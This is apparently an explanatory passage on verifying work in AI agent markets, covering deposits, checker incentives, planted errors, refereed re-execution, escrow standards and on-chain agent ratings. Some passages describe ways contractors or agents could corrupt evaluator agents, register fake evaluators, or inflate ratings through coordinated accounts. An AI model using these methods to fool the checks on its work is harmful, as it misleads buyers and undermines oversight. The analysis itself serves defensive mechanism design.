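If checks wrongly fail 5% of jobs, even the $30 deposit wipes out an honest contractor's profit. Honest contractors would have to raise their prices or leave. A buyer that wants large deposits therefore needs accurate checks, and the cheapest improvement is probably to check each failed job a second time before anyone loses money. If the second check repeats one mistake in five, the rate of wrongful failures falls from 5% to 1%.

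A deposit also helps a buyer choose between contractors, because an honest contractor should be more willing to offer one. Rauba and colleagues compare such signals to a used-car warranty, which costs the seller more if the car is bad. If the buyer catches 25% of false reports and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, a $30 deposit costs a contractor that always cheats an average of $7.50 per job and an honest one $1.50.

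### What to check and what to pay for

If a check costs $2 and always gives the right answer, checking 80% of jobs costs the buyer $1.60 per job, while checking 20% costs 40 cents. Economists study this kind of trade-off as costly verification. The buyer can save more by checking only reports that earn the contractor money. A contractor paid per success gains nothing by inventing a failure, so the buyer can usually accept reports of failure and randomly check only the reports of success.

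The fee should depend on evidence that changes when the contractor does the work badly. The clinic should base it on patients' confirmations on its website rather than the text-message service's "accepted" replies. If 90% of patients who get the text confirm, the clinic can expect about 180 confirmations when all 200 texts arrive and 162 when 20 go missing.

Confirmations can also fall for reasons outside the service's control, such as a fault at a phone network. If the clinic split its texts at random between two services, like the bank with its login codes, and based the fee on the difference in confirmations, the fault would affect both about equally, so neither would lose its fee because of it.

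### Bribing the checker

A contractor that stands to lose $40 would pay a checker up to $40 for a favourable verdict, so a larger deposit raises the bribe it is willing to pay. The condition for honest reporting therefore applies to the checker as well, with the bribe in place of the saved cost. If someone re-examines 10% of the checker's verdicts and always detects a false one, the checker needs at least $400 at stake in fees, future work and deposits to refuse $40. In the Gujarat experiment, the re-checks and the random choice of auditor similarly served to discourage false verdicts.

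Another remedy is to pay the checker for each false report it exposes. If the reward is at least $40, the contractor cannot profitably offer a larger bribe. But the checker then gains by failing good work, so the contractor must be able to appeal to someone who earns nothing from the verdict. A buyer that keeps forfeited deposits has the same conflict of interest.

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists further ways to corrupt an agent that evaluates other agents' work. A contractor could secretly run the evaluator or register many fake evaluators. Selecting evaluators at random offers little protection, because a contractor that controls 60 of 100 registered evaluators has a 60% chance of judging its own work.

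### Why checkers stop checking

An honest checker may stop checking if it never finds a false report. Suppose each check costs the checker $2, and it earns $30 for each false report it finds. When 10% of reports are false, a check earns $3 on average and is worth doing. When deterrence works and only 1% are false, a check earns 30 cents on average, so the checker stops. Contractors can then cheat again until more than one in 15 reports is false, when checking becomes profitable. Rewarding only discoveries therefore can't keep cheating below that level for long.

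The buyer can fix this by planting errors. If it inserts a known false report into 7% of jobs and pays $30 for each one found, a checker earns an average of $2.10 per check even if no contractor cheats. The buyer is in effect paying for the checks, but it also learns whether they take place.

The buyer can also pay the checker a flat fee and penalise it for missing a planted error. A checker that approves everything unread saves $2 per job. If 5% of jobs contain a planted error that any real check would find, the penalty must be at least $40 per missed error to offset that saving. The planted errors have to look ordinary. The buyer must remove them before anyone uses the work, and must not blame the contractor for them.

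### Re-running one step of a disputed job

For some jobs, a buyer can settle a dispute without trusting either side's word. In refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed for ordinary computer programs, the buyer gives the same calculation to two contractors. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree and repeats only that step. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this to machine learning. For a training run of 8,000 steps, it could work like this:

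1. Both contractors save their progress every 400 steps and send the referee a hash of each saved state. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ, for example the pair for step 2,800.
2. The contractors repeat steps 2,401 to 2,800 and send a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps in which the first new difference appeared and send a hash for each.
3. For the single disputed step, they list every operation, with hashes of what went in and what came out.
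4. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ. If one contractor used the wrong operation or inputs, the referee can reject its answer at once. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that operation.

The repeated stretches add less than 6% to each contractor's work. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing the model requires, so a buyer with modest equipment could act as its own referee.

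The method requires honest contractors to get exactly the same result, but processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes processors add numbers in the same order, but it added 58% to the running time of a Llama model with one billion parameters on one type of Nvidia A100 processor. On another A100 with more memory, it added 98% for a model with eight billion parameters.

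Two runs that each take 58% longer than usual cost about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. If the buyer orders the second run for only a random fifth of its jobs, the average cost per job falls to about 1.9 times that of an ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs of the same work cost at least 10,000 times as much as the work, according to Arun and colleagues.

This method works only if at least one of the two contractors is honest. If both return the same wrong answer, perhaps because one company owns both, nobody starts a dispute. The software also supports only calculations on a single processor at 32-bit precision, while companies often run large models across many processors and at lower precision. Because a referee checks results by repeating the calculation, the method can't confirm past events, such as whether the clinic's texts arrived on Monday.

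Arun and colleagues built a prototype. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentChain, a service that combines this kind of dispute with payments and deposits. AgentChain splits the disputed calculation into eight parts each round, so it can find one step among four billion in 11 rounds. This is the developer's own account, and the post gives no evidence of how many customers use the service.

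### Who gets the money when nobody objects

Many agents' jobs are not repeatable calculations, so designers of agent markets also rely on judges. Tomašev and colleagues propose to hold the buyer's payment in escrow, which means that neither side can take it until certain conditions are met. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), would apply the conditions:

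1. The buyer pays the fee into escrow, and the contractor adds a deposit.
2. The contractor reports that the job is complete, which starts a fixed period for objections.
3. If the buyer does not object, the contractor gets its fee and deposit.
4. To object, the buyer has to put up a sum equal to the deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

Developers have already written code for a simpler arrangement. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. The buyer names one evaluator, which can be a person, a program or the buyer itself, and only this evaluator can approve the finished work.

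| | Tomašev and colleagues | Crapis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's deposit | Required | None in the basic version |
| Judge | The buyer, then a panel | One evaluator |
| Appeal | To the panel | None |
| If nobody acts in time | The contractor gets paid | The buyer gets a refund |
| Status | Proposal | Draft standard with working code |

The rule about silence determines who bears the risk when a buyer raises no objection. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, a buyer that notices nothing pays, as happens when customers silently leave a chat with Fin. If the clinic has two days to object and the appointments are next week, it will hear about the missing texts too late. Under the draft standard, the contractor bears the risk, because a buyer that acts as its own evaluator can receive good work, let the deadline pass and take its money back.

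A buyer with good reason to object may also decide not to. Suppose it has paid $10 and must risk $30 to dispute the job. If winning only returns its fee, it should be at least 75% sure of winning before it objects. If the winner also gets the contractor's $30 deposit, 43% is enough. The panel must also be paid, which makes this procedure impractical for a 99-cent customer service conversation. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some small, routine tasks should bypass such arrangements because the overhead would exceed the value of the work.

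In the basic version of the draft standard, a contractor that cheats loses no deposit. An anonymous contractor risks only the fee, so in the $10 example the evaluator would have to catch 80% of false reports. The sample code can also pay the evaluator a share of the fee, but only when it approves the job, which gives it a reason to approve bad work. A company that adopts the standard could remove that incentive by paying the evaluator the same amount for either verdict.

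EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain, a blockchain that verifies that its users are human, announced in March 2026 that it will use the standard. Jobs there could require the buyer or evaluator to be a verified person. This should make it harder to create fake evaluators, but a verified person can still take a bribe.

### Ratings that cost a quarter of a cent

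A reputation system can deter cheating if it makes future business valuable and hard to replace. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registers for AI agents, one each for identities, customer ratings and independent checks on their work. These checks, called validation, could involve re-running a job or obtaining an attestation from secure hardware.

The identity and rating registers have been running since early 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registered agents across three blockchains by 13 May, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed any service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also found many registrations but little activity.

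The ratings were worse, with at least 98.7% of them on each blockchain lacking evidence of a payment or a completed task. An agent's owner can't rate it directly but can do so from a new account. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, a rating cost a median of $0.0027, and one perfect rating was enough to lift the median agent to an average of 90 out of 100. The standard also sets no sensible limits on rating values. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

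Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated, mainly because their accounts had received their first funds from the same source account. A company that sets up accounts for many genuine users could produce the same pattern. However, the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels. Without the flagged ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have had no ratings.

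These ratings therefore add little to *V* in the condition for honest reporting. A contractor that loses its reputation can register again and buy a new reputation for less than a cent. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that a registration means only as much as it costs to create. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of payment with each rating, using medians instead of averages and limiting the influence of any one reviewer. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second account and get most of the money back.

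The register of independent checks could be more useful, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed version operating on the main networks by mid-May. A weakness in its design is that, under a later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, the agent's owner requests the check and names the checker, much as polluting plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. The standard leaves payments and penalties for checkers to whoever runs the checking service.

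### Subjective and delayed results

Deposits work badly when reasonable judges disagree. Suppose a judge of marketing texts rejects 20% of good work as a matter of taste. On the $10 job, an honest contractor loses an average of $2 in fees, which is its whole profit, even without a deposit. If three such judges vote independently, the majority rejects good work about 10% of the time, and the contractor can afford a deposit of up to $9. But three AI judges that run on the same model may share the same tastes and mistakes, which would make their vote less reliable than that of three independent judges.

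Tomašev and colleagues propose that the buyer divide a job into smaller parts until someone can verify each one. The clinic can verify that a text arrived and gave the right date, and it can require a deposit for those parts. Tact is harder to verify, so it would be better for the clinic and the contractor to agree on the wording beforehand than to let a judge decide afterwards whether the contractor gets paid.

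A deposit costs the contractor more the longer it is held. If a contractor's cost of capital is 10% a year, a $30 deposit costs it 25 cents for a month but $3 for a year, which is more than its profit on the job. A security flaw in a program may take more than a year to appear. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, an error found after the period for objections can still lower the contractor's reputation, but the contractor keeps its fee and deposit. The loss of reputation may deter an established company with regular customers, but it won't deter an anonymous agent.
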